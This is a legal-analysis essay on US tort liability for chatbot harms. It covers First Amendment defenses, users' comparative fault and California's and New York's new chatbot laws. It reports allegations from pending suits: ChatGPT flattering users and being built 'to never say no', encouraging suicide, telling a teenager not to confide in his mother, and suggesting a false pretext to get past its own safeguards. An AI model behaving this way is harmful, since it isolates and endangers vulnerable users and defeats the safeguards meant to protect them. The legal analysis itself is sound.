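If a plaintiff gets past Section 230 by showing that a chatbot's replies are the company's own words, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects those words. The First Amendment limits when courts can award damages for speech, and it can defeat a claim even after a jury has found causation. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after apparently trying a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine article. A jury blamed the article and awarded his mother damages. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the article had not urged anyone to try the practice and had warned readers against it.

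### Why a private lawsuit counts as government action

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it can also apply when a private person, such as a mother, sues a company over speech. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement with factual errors. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) explains that the Court held that a state exercises its power when its courts apply tort law to speech. The Court also feared that the threat of damages would silence people who had said nothing wrong.

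Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, thinks this danger is greater for chatbots. An editor can read every sentence before printing it, but a developer can't review everything a chatbot will say, so a developer who fears lawsuits may make the chatbot refuse whole subjects.

Under *Sullivan*, public officials can still win libel suits, but only if they prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. In suits over speech that allegedly led to violence or suicide, courts have usually required plaintiffs to prove much more. If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, AEI expects most tort claims to fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement.

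### The incitement test in suits over songs and broadcasts

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The Supreme Court set this test when it overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction over a speech at a rally.

California courts have applied the test to private injury suits. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a nine-year-old girl alleged that other minors had sexually assaulted her, copying a scene from a recent television film. Her lawyer did not intend to prove incitement, and the appeals court held that negligence was not enough.

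*McCollum v. CBS* concerned a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents would have had to show that the music was intended to cause listeners' imminent suicide and was likely to do so. Osbourne had recorded it years earlier for sale to the general public. The court refused to make artists restrict their work to avoid a possible effect on "emotionally troubled individuals" (quoted in Tone).

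Character Technologies relied on this line of cases in *Garcia*. Its lawyer cited the Osbourne song when asking the court to dismiss the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* says much precedent supports the company's claim that courts dismiss such suits early.

Focusing on software has not always helped plaintiffs avoid these precedents. One family blamed Netflix for a girl's suicide after it released a series about a teenager who kills herself. They said they were suing over the algorithm, which they alleged had picked out vulnerable children to watch the series. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later examined social media platforms feature by feature, rejected that description. Tone reports that the court wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

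In all these cases the defendant had sent one message to the public. Holding it liable would have restricted what millions of other people could read, watch or hear, and most of them would have come to no harm.

### Helping and encouraging

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) also involved a publicly sold work, a manual for contract killers. A man used it to murder three people, and their relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help with a crime. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers and had helped this one, a concession a chatbot company is unlikely to make.

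*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) is closer to a chatbot conversation. A Minnesota nurse posed online as a suicidal young woman and encouraged people he met to kill themselves, and two of them did. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The state's highest court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging, which could have applied to people who merely expressed support for someone's decision, but it upheld the ban on assisting. It also held that the nurse's messages were not incitement, because suicide is legal and so isn't "lawless action".

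The Minnesota decision doesn't bind other states, and Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction despite a free speech challenge. If California followed Minnesota, though, families could lose the negligence per se claims that rest on section 401's ban on encouraging suicide. *McCollum* read that statute to cover only active and intentional participation in a particular suicide. That reading makes the statute easier to defend against a free speech challenge, but it also makes a violation harder for families to prove.

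The distinction between helping and encouraging creates a difficulty for plaintiffs. Encouragement is often easier to connect to the injury, since a user could have found mere information elsewhere, but under *Melchert-Dinkel* the Constitution protects encouragement. In the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), a bystander injured in the Florida State University shooting alleges both, claiming that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. OpenAI responded to both claims in a statement quoted by Reason, saying that ChatGPT gave publicly available facts and did not encourage harm.

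Tone accepts that help can amount to collaboration in a crime, as when a stranger knows that someone plans to rob a particular bank and coaches him through it. But it argues that a developer with so many users has much less reason than that stranger to foresee what any one of them will do.

### Private words that build up over months

A chatbot's reply goes to one person, and the Supreme Court gives speech on purely private matters less protection than speech on public ones. It drew that distinction in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), ruling against a soldier's father who had sued a church for picketing near his son's funeral with signs about public issues. Replies about whether Leah's friends like her seem to concern a private matter. The replies that allegedly persuaded Mathias Habib that life was suffering are harder to classify, because philosophers have published the same idea for centuries.

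Tone suggests comparing a chatbot to a stranger giving advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator was not liable for the taunting, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself. The court ruled on duty, not free speech, and its reasoning doesn't fit a 14-year-old or a man with delusions. A chatbot may also talk with the same person for six months and remember everything he says, which a stranger usually doesn't do.

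The imminence requirement is a more serious obstacle to a claim for cumulative harm. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected a demonstrator who talked of taking the street "later". In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a suit for damages, it protected a boycott leader whose heated speeches came weeks or months before most of the violence. By that standard, nothing Leah's chatbot wrote in the second month could count as incitement to something she did in the sixth.

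Only the last exchanges might qualify. If the jury could consider only the final session, Leah's invented score would drop from 3,000 to 2,980, still far above the 2,000 at which she falls ill. Her injury is depression, which is not an action, let alone a lawless one. Nobody at the company wanted her to be depressed, so she could not prove that the replies were directed at that result.

If courts apply the incitement test literally, almost every claim for cumulative harm from a chatbot's words will fail. A plaintiff's best answer is that the reason for the test's imminence requirement doesn't apply. Justice Louis Brandeis gave that reason in 1927, when he wrote that the remedy for a bad argument is more speech if there is time to answer it. Someone else at a public meeting can answer a speaker, but nobody else heard Leah's conversation. If her chatbot agreed with everything she wrote, each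 additional month brought only more agreement.

A company can respond that Leah was free to talk to other people, and that a lonely reader of gloomy novels is just as cut off from other views. Judges would also have trouble deciding how isolated a user must be. The plaintiff's answer is most convincing where the log shows the chatbot discouraging the user from confiding in anyone else, as the Raines and the Shamblins allege, and weaker where the user was simply alone.

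*Herceg* gives plaintiffs a little support here. The court observed that incitement law had grown out of concern about crowds, and it left open whether written material could ever be incitement. A later court could limit the incitement test to rallies, but it would then have to find another standard for private conversation.

### The ruling on speech in Garcia

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character Technologies filed the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits and argued that the First Amendment barred all the private tort claims. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) describes the company as arguing that the app's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it. Goldman points out that this argument lets a company avoid saying who published the words, which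 could be useful in other disputes, but thinks Character Technologies gave up stronger arguments about its own right to speak.

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Litigants can't usually rely on other people's rights, but the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it was not allowed to serve. Conway thought the company was in a similar position.

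The company still had to show that the output was speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the app's output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike.

Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms choose which posts to show. Barrett thought an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular position carries out a human choice about what to express. She was less sure this was true when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

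Free speech groups wanted an appeals court to take up the question at once. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), and FIRE called AI an "integral and pervasive tool for communication" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties settled without an appellate ruling.

Goldman's main criticism is that words are speech by definition, so a court can ask who is speaking but not whether anyone is. He adds that a concurrence is not law. Calvert also thinks the ruling was a mistake (*Is Chatbot Output Speech?*, AEI, 2025). On a Hoover Institution podcast, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss the view that the First Amendment protects even text no human wrote, because of listeners' interests. One of Volokh's examples is a state that bans AI programs from criticizing its governor.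 If output isn't speech, there would be no obvious First Amendment objection to that law.

Conway's ruling also has defenders. A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, told her that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It compared the output to works that copyright law doesn't protect because no human made them. The comparison is weak, since people have a right to publish facts even though nobody can copyright them. The clinic's better argument is that a judge shouldn't settle the question before there is evidence about how the model works.

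Hilbert reports another argument on the same side, which Austin and Levy call "speech certainty". Under this argument, something is a person's speech only if that person knows what they said when they said it, and an engineer doesn't know what a model will write to each user. This may well show that a reply isn't the engineer's speech, but it doesn't answer the argument about listeners, because a reader can want a text no matter who or what produced it.

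The critics have the stronger argument on whether output is speech, mainly because of cases like Volokh's. But threats and fraud are speech too, and people are liable for both. If Conway had ruled that Character.AI's output was speech, she would still have had to decide how much protection it deserved when the listener was 14 and allegedly dependent on it. Goldman admits he is uncomfortable celebrating the right to receive words that a boy allegedly used to harm himself. The company's best reply is that all its other users have that right too.

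### Flattery as a design choice and as a choice about what to say

Most of the constitutional dispute in a case about sycophancy depends on how a court describes the sycophancy. The complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". On the plaintiffs' view, the people who trained the model chose a setting for a machine, which then agrees with whatever a user believes and has no message of its own. Barrett's concurrence also helps the plaintiffs, because she doubted that an algorithm is expressive if it simply gives each user whatever he will like.

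A company can describe the same training as a decision about how to answer people. A columnist also decides whether to be blunt or kind, and readers may prefer kindness. To find the model defective, a jury must decide that it should have disagreed with the user, and the company can correct that defect only by changing the model's words. That power could reach far beyond delusions, since a jury might also think a chatbot should have challenged a user's religion or his decision to leave his wife. The company can also cite *Angelilli v. Activision*, which Goldman faults Conway for ignoring. A federal court in Illinois rejected claims in that case that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that "addictive" was another way of saying it was good at drawing players in.

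Plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech because no human intended it, but this is in tension with their claim that the company is at fault, which is stronger if there were human intentions behind the output. They can reconcile the two by saying that the company intended the model to be agreeable but did not intend any particular message. That works for training that rewards agreement in general. It works less well for the Raines, who allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to make suicidal users feel heard. Such a specific instruction is good evidence of fault, but it also looks a lot like a choice about what to say.

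A court could avoid choosing between the two descriptions by adjusting the standard of fault, as the Supreme Court has done for libel and threats. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states choose the standard for libel suits by private people, as long as they require some fault. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who had sent hundreds of messages to a singer, it required recklessness for threats, which is less than the intent required for incitement. Applied to chatbots, a rule like the one in *Gertz* would bar strict liability for replies but allow negligence claims, while a rule like the one in *Counterman* would require proof that the company consciously ignored the danger. No court has adopted either rule for chatbots, though both would suit gradual harm much better than the incitement test.

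Some claims don't depend on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A limit on late-night notifications applies whatever the chatbot writes, so it raises a much smaller free speech problem than a rule against flattery. False advertising has no constitutional protection, which helps the states that accuse OpenAI of misleading parents about safety. The answer is less clear for missing age checks. Goldman argued in 2025 that a court can't call their absence a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. A month after the *Garcia* ruling, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexual websites. That decision weakens Goldman's argument, at least for an app that allegedly held sexual conversations with a child.

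The suits over the Florida State University shooting may produce the next ruling. In October 2026, according to Law360, a widow answered OpenAI's free speech defense by arguing that the First Amendment does not shield the company's "conduct". That word fits the description of ChatGPT as a design and not a speaker. Imminence is less of an obstacle for her than for most chatbot plaintiffs, since some of the alleged exchanges took place on the day of the attack. But she would still have to prove intent if the court applied *Brandenburg*, and courts have given factual answers some of their firmest protection, as in the mushroom guide case. As of December 2026, no ruling on her argument has been reported.

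Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggests that the Tumbler Ridge cases could let US courts decide definitively whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. They may be poor test cases, because the families' main complaint is that OpenAI's staff recognized a threat and told nobody. A court can rule on that complaint without deciding whether anything ChatGPT wrote was speech.

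## The user's own share of the fault

A chatbot company that loses on Section 230 and free speech can still argue that the user was to blame. A long conversation gives the company grounds for this argument because the user wrote half of it. Depending on its form, the argument may only reduce the damages or may defeat the claim altogether.

### Fault, misuse and accepted risk

Suppose a man falls from a ladder with a weak rung and sues the manufacturer. If he was also standing on the top step, despite a label telling him not to, the jury can reduce his damages by his share of the fault, under the doctrine of comparative fault. If he had laid the ladder flat and ridden a motorcycle over it, the manufacturer could plead misuse. If he had noticed the weak rung and climbed anyway, he may have assumed the risk. And if he fell because he fainted, the rung did not cause his fall, and the manufacturer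 owes him nothing no matter how careful he was.

Until 1975, any carelessness by the plaintiff defeated a negligence claim in California. The state's supreme court replaced that rule with comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab*, and three years later extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors*. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and the jury should treat it as the sole cause. Lesser misuse can still count as comparative fault.

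Assumption of risk is a complete defense in California mainly when the injured person signed a valid waiver or the danger is inherent in the activity. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a woman injured in a touch football game could not recover damages from another player for ordinary rough play. In most other cases, knowingly taking a risk is comparative fault, which can reduce a person's damages but does not bar the claim.

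The burden of proof also differs. A company can deny causation by arguing that the plaintiff has not proved it, but if it blames the user, it must prove that she was at fault and that her fault contributed to the injury.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine

The fullest statement of this defense so far is the answer OpenAI filed to the Raines' suit on November 25, 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In case the court disagreed, it added that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused the harm "in whole or in part", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The claim would fail if Adam's use of ChatGPT were found to be the whole cause, but a finding that it was part of the cause would only reduce the damages.

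OpenAI's denial and its misuse argument are hard to reconcile. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, summarizes OpenAI as arguing in its filing that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions. But if misusing ChatGPT led to his death, ChatGPT's replies presumably mattered. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, and OpenAI worded the misuse argument conditionally, but a jury might notice the tension.

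The Raines had already addressed most of OpenAI's points in their amended complaint, filed earlier that fall. OpenAI relies on Adam's statement that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes a message in which he dated them to about age 11. But his parents quote another message, from December 2024, in which he said he had never acted on such thoughts. They describe four suicide attempts, all within three weeks of his death and after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

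Adam's history of illness is relevant to causation, but it is not fault, because being ill is not careless. A jury can consider that history when deciding whether he would have died anyway. It should not assign him a percentage of the blame for being ill, especially since a careless defendant is liable even to an unusually vulnerable victim.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over roughly nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. It blames his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care". His parents reply that the referrals were perfunctory and that ChatGPT kept the conversation going afterward. They allege that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, although some of those mentions may have been in the referrals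 themselves. They also allege that ChatGPT told Adam it was wise not to confide in his mother, which would mean that OpenAI is faulting him for not getting help that its own product discouraged.

The terms of use require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. They also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called it amazing to argue that Adam broke these terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Besides the instruction never to quit a conversation about self-harm, the family alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded Adam's age as 16 and that OpenAI did not verify ages or parental consent.

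Breaking a company's rules does not alone prove carelessness, and the breach must also have contributed to the injury. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so his parents might well have agreed if he had asked, in which case his failure to get their consent would not have contributed to the injury.

Finally, OpenAI says that Adam got around the safeguards. His parents accept that he at one point gave a false reason for a question, but they allege that ChatGPT had just suggested it. They also say that OpenAI's rules required the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent, rules that will lead a model to accept even an unconvincing false reason.

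The full log would help a jury decide how much weight to give this, because fifty disguised requests would suggest more fault than one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI complains that the family quoted only selected chats, and the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

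As of December 2026, no court has issued a reported ruling on these defenses in a chatbot case. The coordinated cases were still at an early stage on August 4, when Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### Misuse in a long conversation

OpenAI's terms of use weaken its claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable. Companies rarely forbid conduct they haven't anticipated, so the ban on bypassing safeguards is good evidence that OpenAI expected people to try. Emotional reliance was also a known pattern. The Raines quote Sam Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI's rules for conversations about suicide also suggest that it expected some users to have them.

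A company could correctly answer that a lock maker foresees burglars and still isn't liable for every burglary. But this is an argument about breach, because a company that took reasonable precautions may not have been careless even though the burglary was foreseeable. Some interference with a chatbot could still be extraordinary. If a stranger broke into Leah's account and rewrote her chatbot's settings to torment her, the company would have a plausible misuse defense.

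In a conversation, the misuse may also come long after the harm began. Suppose Leah tells her chatbot in message 1,800 of 3,000 that she is thinking about suicide, and later says some of her questions are for a novel. Her earlier messages are good reason to doubt that explanation, even though someone who read only one of the questions might believe it. If the chatbot had access to those messages, a jury could find that a careful company would have designed it to use them.

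In the invented score, each message adds one point, and Leah falls ill if the total passes 2,000. If she disguised 300 messages, leaving them out would lower her score only from 3,000 to 2,700. She would still have fallen ill, so under the but-for test her evasion should not reduce her damages.

If she disguised all 1,200 messages after message 1,800, then without them she would have stayed at 1,800 and remained well. Her evasion would then be a but-for cause, but not the sole cause, because she also needed more than 800 points from the earlier messages to fall ill. The jury could reduce her damages if it found her careless, but the company should not escape liability completely.

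This makes misuse weak as a complete defense to most claims of cumulative harm. It would work better against a user who had no history with the chatbot and tricked it into giving one dangerous answer.

### Whether trusting the chatbot can be careless

A user can also be at fault for relying too heavily on a chatbot. The Raines say that OpenAI's design cultivated this reliance, and that Adam left the memory feature on, which was the default. If they are right, OpenAI would be blaming him for responding to the design as the company intended.

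Courts have rejected similar arguments about physical safeguards. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), an unguarded machine crushed a young worker's hand. New Jersey's highest court refused to let the manufacturer blame his carelessness, because a guard would have protected him from that carelessness. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the same court refused to let medical staff blame a patient for deliberately injuring herself, since their duty included preventing it. Neither decision binds California courts, and a chatbot company would deny that it had a hospital's duties. But where a company carelessly removed a safeguard against self-harm, the reasoning in both cases supports assigning the user little or none of the fault.

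The argument is weaker for users who had a real chance to protect themselves. An adult may know that a chatbot is software, and friends may have told her to stop using it. Her fault depends on whether she could see the danger and still act on it. A jury could most fairly blame Leah for what she did after the danger was apparent but before she was too ill to stop, for example if she repeatedly lied to get around safeguards.

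Courts traditionally judge adults, including those who are mentally ill, by what an ordinary careful person would do. Many courts are more lenient when the mentally ill person is the one who was hurt. One court might therefore assign a larger share of the fault than another to a delusional man who believed everything his chatbot told him.

A company could also rely on assumption of risk. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI cites a clause under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and agree not to rely on it as their only source of facts. OpenAI also cites its FAQ page, which advises users to verify what ChatGPT writes. These warnings do not cover dependence, and a chatbot's promise that it will always be there for a user gives her nothing to verify.

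California courts will not enforce a waiver against a claim of gross negligence, and a manufacturer generally cannot use one to avoid strict liability for a consumer's injuries. Without a valid waiver, the company would have to argue that encouragement of suicide or delusion is an inherent risk of talking to a chatbot, which would be hard to reconcile with saying that its product is safe.

### Why the answer differs for minors

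The law compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. California treats children under five as incapable of negligence, but a jury can find a 16-year-old partly at fault. Judging whether an ordinary 16-year-old would have recognized the danger is harder than judging whether an adult would. The Raines allege that teenagers are less able to control their impulses and recognize manipulation, and that these design features are especially dangerous for them.

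The terms of use also carry less weight against a minor. In California, minors can generally cancel their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can do so. Adam's parents could therefore try to cancel the "sole risk" clause. Parental consent requirements exist to protect children, so it would be perverse to hold the lack of consent against the child when the company never checked for it.

Age is not always decisive. A 17-year-old who understood the safeguards and spent weeks defeating them might deserve some of the fault, while a dependent adult with delusions might deserve none.

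### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose Leah proves a loss of $10 million. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the company, 30 percent to her, and 20 percent to a former boyfriend who harassed her during the same months. Under pure comparative fault, which California uses, her 30 percent share reduces the amount she can recover to $7 million. The company's share is $5 million and the boyfriend's is $2 million.

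Many states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches a set level. If that level is 50 percent, Leah still gets $7 million, because her share is only 30 percent. If the jury had assigned her 49 percent, she would get $5.1 million with or without the bar. At 50 percent, she would get $5 million under pure comparative fault but nothing under the bar. In a state with the bar, that extra percentage point would cost her $5.1 million, so a company there has a strong incentive to blame the user. Florida changed its rule in 2023 to bar most plaintiffs who are more than 50 percent at fault, so a plaintiff at exactly 50 percent can still recover there.

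These percentages compare how blameworthy each person's contribution was, not how much of Leah's depression each person caused. The 70/30 split in *K.G.M.* divided responsibility only between the two companies, so it is of little use in predicting what share a jury might assign to a user.

A jury should also give shares only to people who were legally at fault. In its answer, OpenAI blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", and Metz reports the company's claim that Adam told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. A friend usually has no legal duty to respond to such signs. Parents do have a duty to care for their children, and a parent's own fault can reduce what that parent recovers for a child's death. Any share assigned to Adam would reduce both parents' recovery. The Raines respond that they could not see his conversations and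 had no reason to suspect the danger.

### Who pays when someone can't

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. If Leah's former boyfriend has no money, she collects the company's $5 million and loses the other $2 million. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole $7 million from the company, which can then try to recover $2 million from him and bears the loss if he cannot pay.

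California combines the two systems. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but severally liable for noneconomic losses, such as suffering. Suppose $4 million of Leah's loss is economic and $6 million is noneconomic. Her own fault reduces her economic recovery to $2.8 million, all of which she can collect from the company. She can also collect half of the $6 million, for a total of $5.8 million.

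| Rule | Company pays if the boyfriend can pay his share | Company pays if he has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $5 million | $5 million |
| California's mixed rule | $5 million | $5.8 million |
| Joint liability | $5 million | $7 million |

California courts have made an exception for companies that supply the same defective product, holding them jointly liable for all the damages under strict liability. According to MLex, the coordinated cases name Microsoft as well as OpenAI, so the exception could matter there if the plaintiffs prove that both companies supplied ChatGPT.

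The mixed rule could matter even more when a user attacks someone else. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to a man who attacked a bar customer, 20 percent to the bar for poor security, and 5 percent to the customer. A California appeals court held that the bar had to pay only its own share of the noneconomic damages. If a jury divided the fault for Suzanne Adams's death similarly, assigning most of it to her son, OpenAI would owe only a small part of the noneconomic damages, even though his crime had not broken the chain of causation.

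## Statutes that change what must be proved

Judges made most of the rules on causation, duty and fault, but legislatures can change them. The new American chatbot laws mostly specify what a careful company must do. An injured user must still prove that the company's failure to do it harmed her. A new European Union directive lets courts presume the causal link in some cases.

### Blaming the machine

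California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). A company therefore cannot argue that its model came to behave in a way nobody chose, so the model, as an intervening actor, caused the harm and the company did not.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), nobody had yet won with this defense. The committee's one example was a case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own mistake about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

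The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses remain (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*, 2025). The final text lets a defendant present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence of other people's fault, so OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine would have died anyway, or that he misused ChatGPT.

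The barred argument can be hard to tell from a permitted one. Suppose Leah's chatbot begins telling her in the fourth month that her friends are bad for her, although nobody trained it to. The company cannot argue that the model did this on its own. But an engineer can testify that no test had shown such behavior, because that bears on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. The judge may have to tell jurors to consider the testimony only on the question of foreseeability.

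AB 316 will probably change little in the current suits, where companies have mostly blamed the user rather than the model. One supporter told the committee that the bill did not limit "the plaintiff's burden of proof".

### A duty to keep a crisis protocol

SB 243, which took effect on the same day, covers companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the statute defines these by what they can do, so it probably reaches some general-purpose chatbots too. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

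Anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. A plaintiff who sues this way doesn't have to prove that the company owed her a duty or that a careful company would have had a protocol. She still has to prove causation, because the injury must be "as a result of" the violation.

The $1,000 minimum helps most with small injuries, because a user who proves some harm need not prove its dollar value. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If Leah mentioned suicide in 60 sessions and the company had no protocol, a court might count one violation or 60, for a minimum of $1,000 or $60,000. Both amounts are far below the $10 million loss in the earlier example, and to recover that loss she would have to connect the missing protocol to her illness.

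The law came too late for the best-known cases, those of Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas, who died in 2025. California statutes generally don't apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature says they do.

### What a missing protocol proves about causation

A breach of the protocol duty proves that a safeguard was missing, but not that it would have worked. A plaintiff can also use the breach in an ordinary negligence claim, through negligence per se. She does not have to show that anyone at the company wanted to encourage suicide, but she must still prove causation.

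The jury would have to imagine Leah's conversation with a lawful protocol in place, and the result depends on what that protocol would have contained. If it needed only to give a hotline number, the company could point to users who ignored dozens of hotline referrals. Leah could answer that the statute requires a protocol for preventing harmful content and lists the hotline referral as only one part of it. That reading fits the words "including, but not limited to". Under it, the jury would also imagine the conversation without the replies that deepened her despair, which would make her case much stronger.

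Timing is a bigger problem for cumulative harm. Peart and colleagues criticize California's and New York's laws for covering only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which misses distress that emerges gradually. Leah first mentions suicide at message 1,800 and falls ill once her invented score passes 2,000, so a referral would come only about 200 messages before she falls ill. A user who becomes delusional without mentioning suicide might never trigger one.

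California's courts have occasionally made a defendant that broke a safety law disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the sign that the law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. The state's supreme court shifted the burden to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. But in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the same court refused to shift the burden for a delivery worker who was attacked at an apartment complex and could not show that more security guards would have prevented the attack.

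A chatbot plaintiff would have trouble using *Haft* because the log usually shows what happened. Her difficulty, like the delivery worker's, is proving what would have happened otherwise. *Haft* would fit better if the company had failed to keep records that would have shown how its software responded.

### Adam's Law and the safer design it supplies

California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, may help claims of slow harm more than the first, though only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named for Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it.

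The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires default settings that only a parent can change. These turn off push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They also turn off memory of earlier conversations, except for users aged 16 and 17 if the company has guardrails against "degradation" of its safety measures. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging a child from confiding in an appropriate adult.

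A child who suffers "an actual harm as a result of a violation" of these rules can sue, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Plaintiffs must still prove causation, but they don't have to construct their own comparison, as they otherwise would, because the jury can imagine the same child using the same chatbot with the limits the statute requires.

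Suppose Leah had been 15 and had sent 1,100 of her 3,000 messages after her first two hours of use in a day. With the daily limit, her score would have been 1,900 and she would have stayed well. The company could still argue that she would have spent the extra time on a rival's chatbot, since the limit covers only chatbots under one company's control. Proving that a missing limit mattered is easier than proving that memory did, because memory had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

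The law could also improve the evidence. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must keep the records that indicate a risk of self-harm for at least three years, and it must not delete her account during that time. However, this duty does not cover the old model, which an expert would need to replay the conversations, and it does not clearly cover the ordinary early conversations where a slow decline may have begun. A company must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and its assessment could later help show which harms it foresaw.

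When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute lets a company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting the parents. This is less strict than Lecher's report that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A family that blames the lack of an alert would have to show that the company was obliged to send one.

SB 1119 also appears to leave a temporary gap in the rules for minors. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, it repeals SB 243's special rules, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but the replacements don't apply until July. A child hurt in between could still rely on the crisis protocol duty, which covers users of all ages.

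### New York leaves enforcement to the state

New York has required a crisis protocol since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" that a user expresses. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

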